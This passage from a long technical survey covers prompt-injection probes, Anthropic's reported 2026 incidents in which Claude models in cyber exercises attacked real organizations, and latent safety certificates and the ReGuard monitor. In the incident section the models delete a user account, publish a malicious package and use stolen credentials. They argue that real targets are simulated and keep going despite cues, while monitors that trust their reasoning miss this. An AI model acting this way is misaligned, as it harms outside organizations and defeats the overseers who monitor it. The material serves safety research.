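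Probes trained on prompt injection transfer much better. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. They trained linear probes to predict, at each turn, whether the latest tool result contained an attacker's instructions. The training data covered 8 combinations of environment, attack and system prompt, and the test data covered 16 others in which all three were new. They used the same test data to choose each model's best layer, where AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.98.

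The probe for Qwen3-8B also reached 0.97 on two other collections of attacks, and 0.94 on a Chinese version of the tasks after training only in English. When attackers repeatedly rewrote their instructions until the agent obeyed, the probes still detected the attacks, scoring 0.999 for Qwen3-8B and 0.992 for Gemma-4-31B.

These figures measure exposure to attacks, not harm, because a turn counts as positive whenever the tool result contains an attack, even if the agent doesn't obey it. The agent often did obey. In the hardest settings, attacks on Qwen3-8B succeeded 47% of the time, although the model's hidden states contained a clear sign that an attack was present. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap, and it resembles the gap between judgement and choice in *Says Block, Still Acts*.

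The remedy also changes the model's behaviour through text. When the probe's score on the hidden state passes a threshold, the system inserts a short warning about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning, and keeps doing so for the next three turns.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: with defence | Ordinary tasks completed: no defence | Ordinary tasks completed: with defence |
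|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

AUROC does not determine a false-alarm rate, which depends on the threshold. The last two columns are a more practical measure of how much false alarms disrupt ordinary tasks, because they come from tasks without any attack. The largest drop in completion was 5.6 points, for Qwen3.5-9B. Inserting the warning at every turn, without a probe, stopped about as many attacks but reduced completion of ordinary tasks further in all six models, to 54% for Qwen3-8B.

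Attack success here is closer to a world-state measure than the scores in the other studies are. The attacks come from AgentDojo, where a test function for each task checks whether the attacker achieved the goal, usually by inspecting the simulated accounts, bookings or messages after the run.

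## The July 2026 disclosure: Claude models that took real systems for simulated ones

AgentDojo's attacks affect only simulated accounts. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during security exercises that were also supposed to be simulated. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the events. Anthropic revised part of its explanation in a longer assessment published on 9 September.

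### The exercises and the open connection

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a machine on a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information, the flag. The exercises measure what a model could do in an attack, so Anthropic ran them without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products. The models still had their usual safety training. An outside firm, Irregular, supplied the environments.

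The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. It did not specify where the model could look for the flag. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in the environment could reach the internet, and neither company knew this until late July.

Anthropic found the intrusions in its own records. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic began its review two days later and examined 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six runs, Claude gained unauthorised access, and four of these affected the same organization. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions.

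The review missed some runs that also had internet access. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider scan of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

### How each model read the evidence

In four runs, **Claude Opus 4.7** broke into a real company's website after failing to find the flag where it was supposed to be. The company had nearly the same name as the fictional one in the exercise. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data, and in one run it deleted a user's account. Its written reasoning described the website and its users as real, but this did not lead it to stop in any of the four runs. It treated the company as part of the exercise because the names matched and the exercise network could reach the site.

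Early in its run, **Claude Mythos 5** wrote that publishing a malicious software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution." It then decided that the internet it was using was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine security certificates and partly because the system clock showed 2026. It published the package in a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it within an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to enter its database. When automated scanners installed the package, the model took them for scripted actors. The session timed out while it was preparing another package.

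**An internal research model**, which Anthropic doesn't name, was the only one of the three to stop because its target was real. Its assigned target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. While looking for it, the model reached the internet and used about 50,000 tokens testing whether what it had found was real. Some evidence, such as genuine certificates, suggested that it was, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet and broke into a neighbouring system, which it took for another competitor's exercise. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and ended the attack.

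The model may have stopped by luck. Anthropic repeatedly restarted the research model from just before that decision and let it take up to ten more actions. It stopped in only 5.5% of these replays. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each set of ten actions, it would still be going after 100 actions in about 57% of cases. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent.

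In the January incident, the early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and then issued a command to end the task. The command failed because of a mistake in Anthropic's test software. The model tried to end the task seven more times during the run, but it also looked for other routes to the flag and broke into an outside party's machine. When Anthropic gave the research model a working way to quit, it abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of finding that its target was gone.

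### Operational failure or misalignment

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure." The harness is the software and test environment around the model. On this view, the models did what the exercise asked, and a false prompt led them, arguably reasonably, to mistake real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic made one exception, writing that the lengths to which Mythos 5 went to publish the package fell short of ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed about its environment.

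By September, Anthropic no longer accepted that the models' stated beliefs explained their behaviour. It wrote that it should have avoided strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, because they interpreted evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and for recklessness, because they tended to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It still thought that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

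### The part played by the network connection

The two explanations are compatible. Training influences how a model responds to evidence that a target is real, and an attack can harm a real company only if the model can reach the company's systems.

Much the same conduct would have been harmless in the intended environment. Opus 4.7's first attempt to reach the real company would have produced a connection error, and its later steps would have been different because each one depended on the previous reply. In a sufficiently detailed replica of the internet, which two of the models had concluded they were in, every step could have been the same without affecting anyone outside. The network and its instructions could be identical on the real internet and in the replica, while T, the rule that turns actions into effects, differed.

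This makes it hard to choose a certified set. The exercise requires the model to attack something, so a set that excluded every attack would prevent both the intrusions and the exercise. The filters on Anthropic's public models would have had this effect. When Anthropic ran them on the records of the first three incidents, the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, on the instructions for the exercise.

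### Whether a better estimate of the world would have helped

Unlike the identical replies from the test and production databases in the earlier example, the replies in these incidents contained clues that the systems were real. Anthropic showed each tool result from Mythos 5's run to separate copies of the model, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the run, the model clearly interpreted new evidence this way in its reasoning in only 1% of actions. For the research model, the figures were 66% and 31%, counting only the period when it was testing whether the internet was real.

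The information was therefore available, and the research model eventually used it. A hidden state that tracked the surroundings more accurately might have prevented some of the harm. In principle, a certified set could also have distinguished the real internet from a simulation.

A more accurate estimate helps only if the model acts on it. Anthropic tested this by editing the records just before important decisions and replaying them:

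| Model | What Anthropic added | Replays in which the model carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the systems were real | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was on the public internet | 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system prohibiting access | 23% |
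| Opus 4.7 | A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |
| Research model | Nothing | 94.5% |
| Research model | A sentence in its own reasoning saying that the target was real | 0% |

The percentages are not comparable between models. For example, those for Opus 4.7 include replays in which it only read pages or data. After the plain statement, Mythos 5 also looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

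The signs of reality made Mythos 5 more likely to say that the target might be real (in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%), but it went ahead about as often as before. *Says Block, Still Acts* found a similar gap between judging an action and choosing it.

Opus 4.7 had already correctly identified the company as real, so more evidence of this made little difference. Its mistake was about whether the company had agreed to the attack, which is also a fact about the world, and the model had no good evidence on it. When Anthropic asked the model whether it was authorised, it answered yes in 75% of cases, but when Anthropic then asked who had given permission, it answered every time that it had none.

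A separate case suggests that even a plain statement that its targets are real does not always stop Mythos 5. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that AISI found the model kept attempting attacks after repeatedly receiving information that its targets were real people unconnected with the test. The model often acknowledged that the attacks could cause harm.

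### Measurements inside the models

Anthropic also examined the models' hidden states with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that turns activations into a written description. Mythos 5's reasoning referred to a simulated environment at 234 actions. At 44 of these (19%), the tool's description indicated that the environment was real, although the surrounding text contained no such doubt.

A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. In sentences that described the environment as simulated, it associated activations with words of doubt such as "perhaps" at 11.6% of token positions, compared with 8.2% in a matched sample.

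Anthropic considers these results only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The autoencoder can produce false descriptions, and the second tool gives only scores for single words. Even if every description were correct, an alarm based on the first signal would not have gone off at 190 of the 234 actions, although a single alarm could have been enough to end the run. An operator would also need to know how often the signal appears when an environment really is simulated, which Anthropic does not report.

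The incidents illustrate why an internal-state bound needs facts about the world, but none of these measurements tests such a bound. Anthropic did not define a certified set for the models or check whether their hidden states had stayed in one, so the incidents do not show a certificate failing.

### Changes to the surroundings

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, describes the first changes. Many of them act on the model's surroundings:

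- Anthropic moved its high-risk internal exercises to stronger isolation. It asked outside testers to block internet access by default and to verify this before every evaluation.
- Testers should confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look elsewhere.
- A new classifier looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. It blocks the action before the tool runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so it is a gate in the sense used here.

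Anthropic later found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in these incidents. Other monitors did less well. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks an agent's proposed actions, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic suggests that the last figure is low because the research model's run looked too much like an ordinary exercise.

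Another monitor, which reviews records afterward, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it relied on the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. A monitor that relies on an agent's description of its environment can make the same mistake as the agent.

Under the new rules for prompts, every prompt should state which systems are in scope and phrase limits as instructions, because an instruction such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone misconfigures the network, when "You do not have internet access" would be false. Instructions work only if the model follows them, however. In replays, a reminder to stay in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of cases when it was the latest message, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

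### Changes to the models

Anthropic also changed its reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for the results. It paused its higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and continued repairing tasks that rewarded cheating. It is also adding more tasks that teach a model where to stop. In some of these, a legitimate obstacle makes the task impossible, and the model earns a reward only if it accepts that.

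Anthropic had left early versions of such tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now calls leaving them out a mistake. Anthropic compared Mythos 5 with a version trained on more of the tasks, using a scale from 1 to 10 on which higher scores mean more biased reasoning. Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, and the version trained on more of the tasks averaged about 2.8.

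Newer models also behave better in tests, although these results do not isolate the effect of the changes. In a simulated exercise based on the incidents, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a later test with more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened environment. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of them, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 and its public counterpart, Fable 5.2, also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

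## Two vehicles and a cart-pole: when a latent certificate carries over to the real system

In those incidents, nobody could say in advance how wrong a model's internal picture of its surroundings might be. Engineers can measure that error for some simple machines and leave a safety margin to cover it. In *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, Paul Lutkus and three colleagues prove when a certificate for a compressed description of a system also holds for the system itself.

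Engineers call the compressed description a latent state, and a network's hidden state is one example. They compress the state because finding a barrier function gets much harder as the number of variables grows. Two or three numbers are easier to certify than a full set of positions, angles and speeds.

### An encoder, a model and a latent safe set

The encoder E maps the world state s to a latent state z = E(s), whereas in the earlier equations for an agent it took the history of observations and actions. The controller computes its action from z alone. A latent dynamics model G predicts the next latent state from z and the controller's action.

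The latent safe set, Z, contains a latent state only if no world state in the failure set maps to it:

Z = {z : no s in F has E(s) = z}

Suppose F contains every state in which two vehicles are too close together. If the encoder keeps the position of one vehicle relative to the other, the latent state determines the distance between them, and Z contains every latent state in which that distance is large enough. If the encoder keeps only the first vehicle's position, Z is empty, because the second vehicle could be too close to the first wherever the first is.

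The conjugacy error, γ, is the largest mismatch between the model's prediction and the real system's behaviour. If s′ is the world state that follows s,

γ = the largest value of ‖E(s′) − G(E(s))‖ over all world states s in the region of interest

The first term is the encoding of the true next state, and the second is the prediction of that encoding from the current latent state. Because γ is a maximum, a single badly predicted state can make it large. A variant definition decodes the prediction and measures the mismatch in the original state space.

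### The theorem and its margin

Let b be a barrier function on latent states that satisfies the usual inequality under the model, b(G(z)) ≥ (1 − α) · b(z). Let L be the most b can change per unit of distance in latent space. The discrete-time theorem of Lutkus and colleagues also requires every latent state with b(z) ≥ −Lγ/α to be in the latent safe set. If the real system starts in a state where b(E(s)) ≥ −Lγ/α, it always stays in such states and never enters F.

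The proof takes three steps:

1. The barrier inequality holds for the model's prediction, so b is at least (1 − α) · b(E(s)) there.
2. The true next latent state is at most γ away from the prediction, so b differs by at most Lγ. Therefore b(E(s′)) ≥ (1 − α) · b(E(s)) − Lγ.
3. Call the margin m = Lγ/α, so that Lγ = αm. If b(E(s)) ≥ −m, the right-hand side is at least −(1 − α)m − αm = −m, and the next state is inside the same limit.

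With L = 2, γ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, the margin is 0.2. With γ = 0.5, it is 2. The table shows the lowest values that b could reach if the system starts at b = 0 and the model is wrong by the full γ, in the worst direction, at every step:

| Conjugacy error | Step 0 | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.05 | 0 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.175 | −0.2 |
| γ = 0.5 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.75 | −2 |

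The errors stay bounded because the barrier inequality also applies where b is negative, and there it brings b back toward zero by a fraction α per step. A smaller α makes this correction weaker, so the margin is larger. *On transferring safety certificates across dynamical systems* (2026) takes a related approach, using a function that limits how far the outputs of two systems can differ.

We can test the theorem on the reactor from the earlier example. Its hidden unit, h = tanh(x), depends only on the temperature deviation x, so it is a proper encoder. If the real growth factor and the latent model's are both 1.2, then γ = 0, and a bound of ±0.99989 on h carries over to a bound of ±4.9 degrees on x. Now suppose the model uses 1.2 but the real factor is 1.3. The largest mismatch occurs about 1.1 degrees from the target, where the next hidden value is 0.56 and the model predicts 0.48, so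 γ is about 0.08.

With b(h) = 0.99989 − |h|, L is 1 and the margin is at least 0.08. Every value the hidden unit can take is then within the margin, including those it takes beyond 10 degrees. The condition on the latent safe set fails, so the theorem gives no guarantee. This is correct, because this reactor overheated from a start of 4 degrees.

### Balancing a pole

The first experiment concerns stability rather than safety. A cart-pole is a cart with a pole hinged to it, and the controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. Its state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Lutkus and colleagues trained a small network to compress these four numbers to two, along with a latent model that predicts the next pair.

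The certificate is a Lyapunov function, V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. Under the latent model, V must shrink at each step to at most a fraction ρ of its previous value. In the real system, the model's error can add as much as Lγ to V at each step, so V is guaranteed to fall only to about Lγ/(1 − ρ).

Lutkus and colleagues estimated L at 25.60, γ at 0.0183 and ρ at 0.85, which gives a bound of 3.13. When they replaced Lγ with the largest effect the model's error actually had on V, they got 1.93. The theorem's bound is therefore somewhat loose here, but of the right order of magnitude. It applies when V starts at 6.71 or below. If V starts at 6, for example, it would be at most about 3.7 after ten steps, or a fifth of a second.

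These figures come from checks on a grid and on simulated runs, and the error could be larger between grid points. Lutkus and colleagues say that they have not rigorously verified the cart-pole's stability, and that the experiment illustrates how the theorem would apply if someone had formally checked its conditions.

A small V also does not guarantee that the real cart is near its target. The encoder turns four numbers into two, so many different cart-pole states share the latent state at which V is zero. The simulated cart did reach the true target, but that result does not follow from the theorem.

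### Keeping two vehicles apart

The second experiment concerns safety and comes closer to a full proof. The controlled vehicle can move in any direction, and the other drives in a straight line at a speed of 1. They must stay at least 4.5 units apart. The full state consists of six numbers that give the position and heading of each vehicle.

This time, Lutkus and colleagues chose an encoder instead of training one. It keeps three numbers, two for the relative position of the vehicles and one for the heading of the controlled vehicle. The latent model also uses the other vehicle's heading, which never changes. Since the relative position determines the distance between the vehicles, the latent safe set contains exactly the latent states in which they are at least 4.5 apart.

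An unknown disturbance can push the controlled vehicle at a speed of up to 1. The model ignores this disturbance but is otherwise exact, so γ = 1. The barrier is the distance minus 5, which changes by at most one unit per unit of movement, so L = 1. Because the system moves continuously, α can exceed 1, and the formula for the margin stays the same. With α = 2, the margin is 1/2, so a barrier set at 5 guarantees a distance of at least 4.5.

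They also prove that the vehicle can always satisfy the barrier condition if its wheels can turn fast enough. For these settings, their formula requires wheels that can reach a speed of about 0.39, and the simulated wheels could reach 5.

In the simulation, a simple controller steered the controlled vehicle towards the other's starting point, which would have brought the two too close. The disturbance always pushed the controlled vehicle straight towards the other. A filter changed the steering only as much as the barrier condition required, and the vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 to the other.

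Even with the same barrier and latent model, the guarantee depends on facts about the road. If the disturbance could reach 2, γ would be 2 and the guaranteed distance would be only 4. If the other vehicle turned round while the model still used its old heading, the model's error in relative velocity could grow by 2. With the original disturbance, γ would then be 3 and the guaranteed distance 3.5.

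### What the encoder leaves out

A certificate can be invalid even when the conjugacy error is small. *Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) demonstrates this with a cart-pole whose encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. Without friction, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or velocity, so a latent model can predict the pole perfectly, with γ = 0.

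In their version, the system is safe while the cart stays within 2 metres of the centre of its track. They simulated two runs in which the pole started at the same angle. In the first, the cart started at rest in the centre, and in the second, it started 1.5 metres away and moving. The latent states and the controller's actions were identical throughout, so no monitor given only these could distinguish the runs. The carts left the track at opposite ends, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

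This is consistent with the theorem. The cart could be off the track whatever the pole is doing, so the latent safe set is empty and no barrier can meet the theorem's condition.

Mootz and colleagues quantify the information the encoder loses. For each latent state, they pick one of the world states that the encoder maps to it as a reference, and ask how much less safe the others could be. They add the largest such difference, D, to the margin, which becomes Lγ/α + D. The barrier must also not overstate how safe the reference state is.

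D is finite if the hidden quantity decays on its own. In one example, the barrier value is 0.5 and the hidden quantity can lower the true safety value by 0.4, leaving 0.1. If the hidden quantity decays more slowly, it settles at a higher level, and the true safety value can fall below zero while the barrier value is still 0.5. If it grows without limit and keeps reducing safety, no certificate exists.

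They also trained 30 pairs of cart-pole encoders. One encoder in each pair had the extra training goal of making the cart's position easy to recover from the latent state.

| | Ordinary encoders | Encoders trained to keep the cart's position |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimate of D | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable safety bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

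On this safety scale, 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 metres of track and 0.032 to about 6 centimetres. Judging by γ alone would have slightly favoured the worse encoders. The estimates come from samples, so they are not certificates. All 59 encoders in the table kept the cart on the track, so they differ in what engineers could hope to prove. The table leaves out one ordinary encoder that let the cart run off the track, and the barrier value was still 0.26 when the cart reached the edge.

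A physical robot can fail for the same reason. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and a safety filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72 °C. With only an ordinary camera, which does not show temperature, the filter failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials. When an infrared camera was added, the filter lifted the pan every time.

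In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that might or might not contain rice. With only camera input, the robot's model rated a spill as unlikely in more than half of the movements that caused one. Kim and colleagues then made the robot stop at a lower predicted risk. With this change, it spilled from a full bottle in 14% of trials, but completed the harmless pour from an empty bottle in only 18%. A robot that could also feel the bottle had the same spill rate and completed 60% of the harmless pours.

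Larger systems make γ harder to control. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Points to Sets*, applied the theorem to a simulated drone that carries a hanging load through a gate. Their encoder compresses 16 numbers to eight. The largest conjugacy error in 547 test steps near the gate was 2.46. Their controller left an allowance of 0.36 in vertical clearance for model error, but the worst case required about 2.7. They acknowledge that the model does not yet certify transfer to the real system.

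The method still helped in practice. It checks the barrier at every state within the sensors' margin of error, rather than only at a single estimate of the drone's state. The drone passed through the gate in all five test scenarios, compared with one of five using the single estimate. In 4.1% of all checks, the single estimate satisfied the barrier but some other state within the margin of error did not.

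### The conditions applied to a language-model agent

Lutkus and colleagues do not discuss language models, and neither do these follow-up studies. The analysis below, which applies their conditions to the database agent, is original and not a published result.

The theorem requires an encoder that computes the latent state from the world state, but an agent's hidden state is a function of its history. Two agents can face identical databases and have different hidden states because only one of them has read a warning, so no function of the databases alone could produce both hidden states.

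A formal fix is to count the conversation as part of the world state, which makes the hidden state a function of the world state, as the theorem requires. But the failure set must then include every pairing of a damaged database with a conversation that could accompany it. This moves the difficulty to the latent safe set. Mootz and colleagues list encoders that depend on history as an open problem, and Lutkus and colleagues say the same of settings where the controller observes only part of the state.

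The theorem also assumes that the controller chooses one action for each latent state, whereas a language model's runtime draws tokens at random. An operator could meet this assumption by having the runtime always take the most probable token. Otherwise, the theorem would need a probabilistic version, which Lutkus and colleagues leave to future work.

**The conjugacy error.** A latent model for the agent would have to predict the agent's next hidden state, which depends on what the tool returns. In the example of the two identical-looking databases, the agent has the same hidden state and sends the same delete command in both cases. Suppose the test server replies "done", while the live server replies "done" and then sends an alarm. The agent's next hidden state is h₁ with the test server and h₂ with the live server.

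The latent model starts from the same information both times, so it makes a single prediction. That prediction cannot be close to both h₁ and h₂, and it must be at least half the distance between them away from one or the other. Therefore

γ ≥ ‖h₁ − h₂‖ / 2

If the two hidden states are 10 units apart, no amount of training can bring γ below 5. With L = 1 and α = 0.5, the margin is then at least 10.

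If both servers reply only "done", this lower limit disappears and γ could be zero, even though one server has just lost its customer records. A low γ may therefore mean that the latent model is good, or only that the tools report too little. The cart-pole encoder that ignored the cart had the same problem.

An upper limit on γ is harder to obtain because it must cover every reply a tool might give in any world state under consideration. That requires an environment model. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), even strong language models are unreliable environment simulators when given only a prompt, and their errors compound over several steps.

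Access to the real environment improves such predictions. In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) note that a company's workspace may contain millions of files, too many to put in a prompt. Their simulator therefore sends read-only queries to the real system before it predicts the result of an action. Agents that used it to choose between possible courses of action had task success rates 40 percentage points higher, on average, than agents whose simulator worked from a single prompt. An average gain in task success does not give an upper bound on γ. The predictions also use facts from the queries that may not be in the agent's hidden state.

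A hidden state belongs to the latent safe set only if no unsafe world state could occur alongside it. In the database agent's case, a colleague might have just deleted a live customer record on a server the agent has never looked at. This is possible whatever the agent's hidden state is, even if it preserves every word of the conversation. The latent safe set is therefore empty, and no barrier function on hidden states can satisfy the theorem, however small γ is.

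A narrower failure set can help. Suppose F contains only the world states in which the agent itself has deleted a live record. If a hidden state reliably shows that the agent has not yet sent a delete command, it cannot occur with an unsafe world state, so it belongs to the latent safe set. Once the agent has sent the command to the address labelled TEST_DB, its hidden state is no longer in the set, because the label may be wrong, so a certificate would have to forbid the command.

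Someone must also verify the barrier inequality throughout the region of interest. Lutkus and colleagues could do this with a grid over the cart-pole's two latent numbers, which takes 100 checks at ten points per number. At ten points each, a grid over 4,096 activations would have 10⁴⁰⁹⁶ points, so the proof would have to use the structure of the network or of the barrier instead.

### Settings that come closer

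The conditions are easiest to meet where fixed rules govern the world and the agent can see everything that matters for harm. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how well language models predict the next state in five text environments. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on recorded runs predicted the next state exactly in 99.87% of cases in ALFWorld (a simulated household), 98.60% in a simulated science laboratory, 79.05% in a simulated online shop and 48.90% in a collection of software tools.

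An accuracy of 99.87% still means about one wrong prediction in 770, and γ depends on the worst of these errors. In the household and the laboratory, the model also received a full description of the starting state, which could include things the agent had not seen, such as the contents of a closed drawer. But programmers wrote the rules of these environments, so it may be possible to replace the learned model with those rules and calculate γ instead of estimating it.

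A language model that steers a simple machine is another candidate. If the model chooses among a few fixed commands and reliable sensors report every quantity relevant to safety, a latent state made of the sensor readings could satisfy the conditions, much as the relative position did for the two vehicles. Engineers would still need to know how strongly the machine's surroundings can disturb it.

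Software can come close in a sealed container that only one agent can change. Suppose F is the set of states in which any file on a protected list is missing or altered. After every command, a program outside the agent's control records a fingerprint of each listed file, a short code computed from its contents. If no two versions of a file share a fingerprint, the record shows whether the world state is in F. If the effects of the permitted commands on these files are also fully known, γ is zero.

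In this last case, the latent state is the record of fingerprints, and the proof does not use the language model's activations. Using the activations as the latent state would require showing that they always contain the same information as the record, even after a long conversation or a misleading message.

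## ReGuard: a safety monitor trained on consequences

Pandya and colleagues built ReGuard, short for "recovery guardrail", a small language model that monitors another agent. They trained it on simulated runs to learn which situations lead to harm. ReGuard receives the same description of the world as the agent and estimates whether the agent's proposed action will lead to a failure at any later point. If so, it substitutes its own action. It doesn't need access to the agent's activations or weights, so one copy can protect several different agents.

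### From outcomes to a safety value

Pandya and colleagues treat the agent's task as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent sees only observations of the state. The earlier equations for an agent's loop describe such a process.

The failure margin ℓ(s) is positive outside the failure set and negative inside it. In the driving test, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping test it is the budget minus the total in the cart.

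A positive margin now does not rule out failure later. The safety value V therefore looks at the whole future. For a latent state z, which encodes the recent observations and actions,

V(z) = max over policies of ( min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) )

The minimum is the closest the system ever comes to failure, and the maximum assumes the best possible actions from now on. If V(z) is zero or more, some course of action avoids failure for good. If it is negative, the system will fail whatever the agent does. Like BarrierSteer's certified set, {z : V(z) ≥ 0} is a set of hidden states, but its boundary comes from distances and sums of money in the world instead of the labels on text that BarrierSteer uses.

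Nobody can try every possible future, so the calculation proceeds one step at a time:

- Q(z, a) = min{ ℓ(s′), E[V(z′)] }
- V(z) = max over actions a of Q(z, a)

Here s′ and z′ are the next world state and latent state, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Q scores an action by the smaller of two margins, the one right after the action and the best one achievable from then on.

The guardrail uses Q both to monitor the agent's actions and to choose a fallback. If Q is positive for the agent's proposed action, the monitor lets it through. Otherwise, the guardrail falls back to the action with the highest Q.

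### Too late to turn

The car in the driving test moves 5 metres per step and cannot brake, and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. Suppose it is heading straight for the edge of the road, 13 metres away, with no obstacles nearby. The table shows its distance from the edge:

| Choice | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn hard at once | 13.0 | 8.1 | 4.1 | 1.6 |
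| Go straight once, then turn hard | 13.0 | 8.0 | 3.1 | −0.9 |

After one step, the car is about 8 metres from the edge in both cases. In the first, it has turned by 24 degrees. In the second, it still points straight at the edge and needs 12 metres to turn parallel to it, so it will leave the road even though its next step is safe.

If the car turns immediately at the start, its closest approach is about 1 metre, so Q = min(8.1, 1) = 1. If it goes straight first, the best remaining turn takes it about 4 metres past the edge, so Q = min(8, −4) = −4. A monitor using Q blocks going straight while the car still has room to turn.

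A one-step monitor checks only whether the next state is a failure, so it would allow both choices at the start. In the second case, it would also allow the hard turn at step 1 and raise an alarm only at step 2, when every available action takes the car off the road.

### Learning from a simulator

In the driving test, the guardrail receives a few lines of text giving the car's position and heading, its distances to the road edges, and the distance and direction of two obstacles. It answers with a letter for left, straight or right. After each answer, the simulator moves the car and calculates the margin from the true state. Pandya and colleagues used this margin to train a language model with about a billion parameters for 66 hours on one graphics card.

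Repeating the calculation of Q above does not always lead to a single stable answer, so they trained on a discounted version:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) · ℓ(s′) + γ · min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

ReGuard uses γ = 0.99, which gives the immediate margin a small extra weight and makes the values slightly too high. Suppose an action leaves the car 20 metres from any danger, but the best it can do afterwards still puts it 0.1 metres off the road. The original formula gives −0.1. The discounted one gives 0.2 − 0.099, or about 0.1, so the monitor would allow the action.

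The learned Q is also only an approximation. No one has bounded its error, as the transfer theorem for the two vehicles requires, or proved that it satisfies either formula in every state. ReGuard therefore has no certificate, even though its definitions come from control theory.

### Driving results

In the main driving test, each method steered the car at every step. The version of the paper Pandya and colleagues published in July 2026 gives the same figures as their preprint:

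| Method | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training as ReGuard, with access to the true world state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| One-step method, perfect labels | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| One-step method, realistic labels | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The two one-step methods start from the same language model and use the same training algorithm, which rewards each steering choice separately. They differ in how each choice is labeled good or bad. The perfect labels are based on which way the controller in the first row would steer. The realistic labels come from another language model, which reads the description of the scene and predicts whether the choice will keep the car safe.

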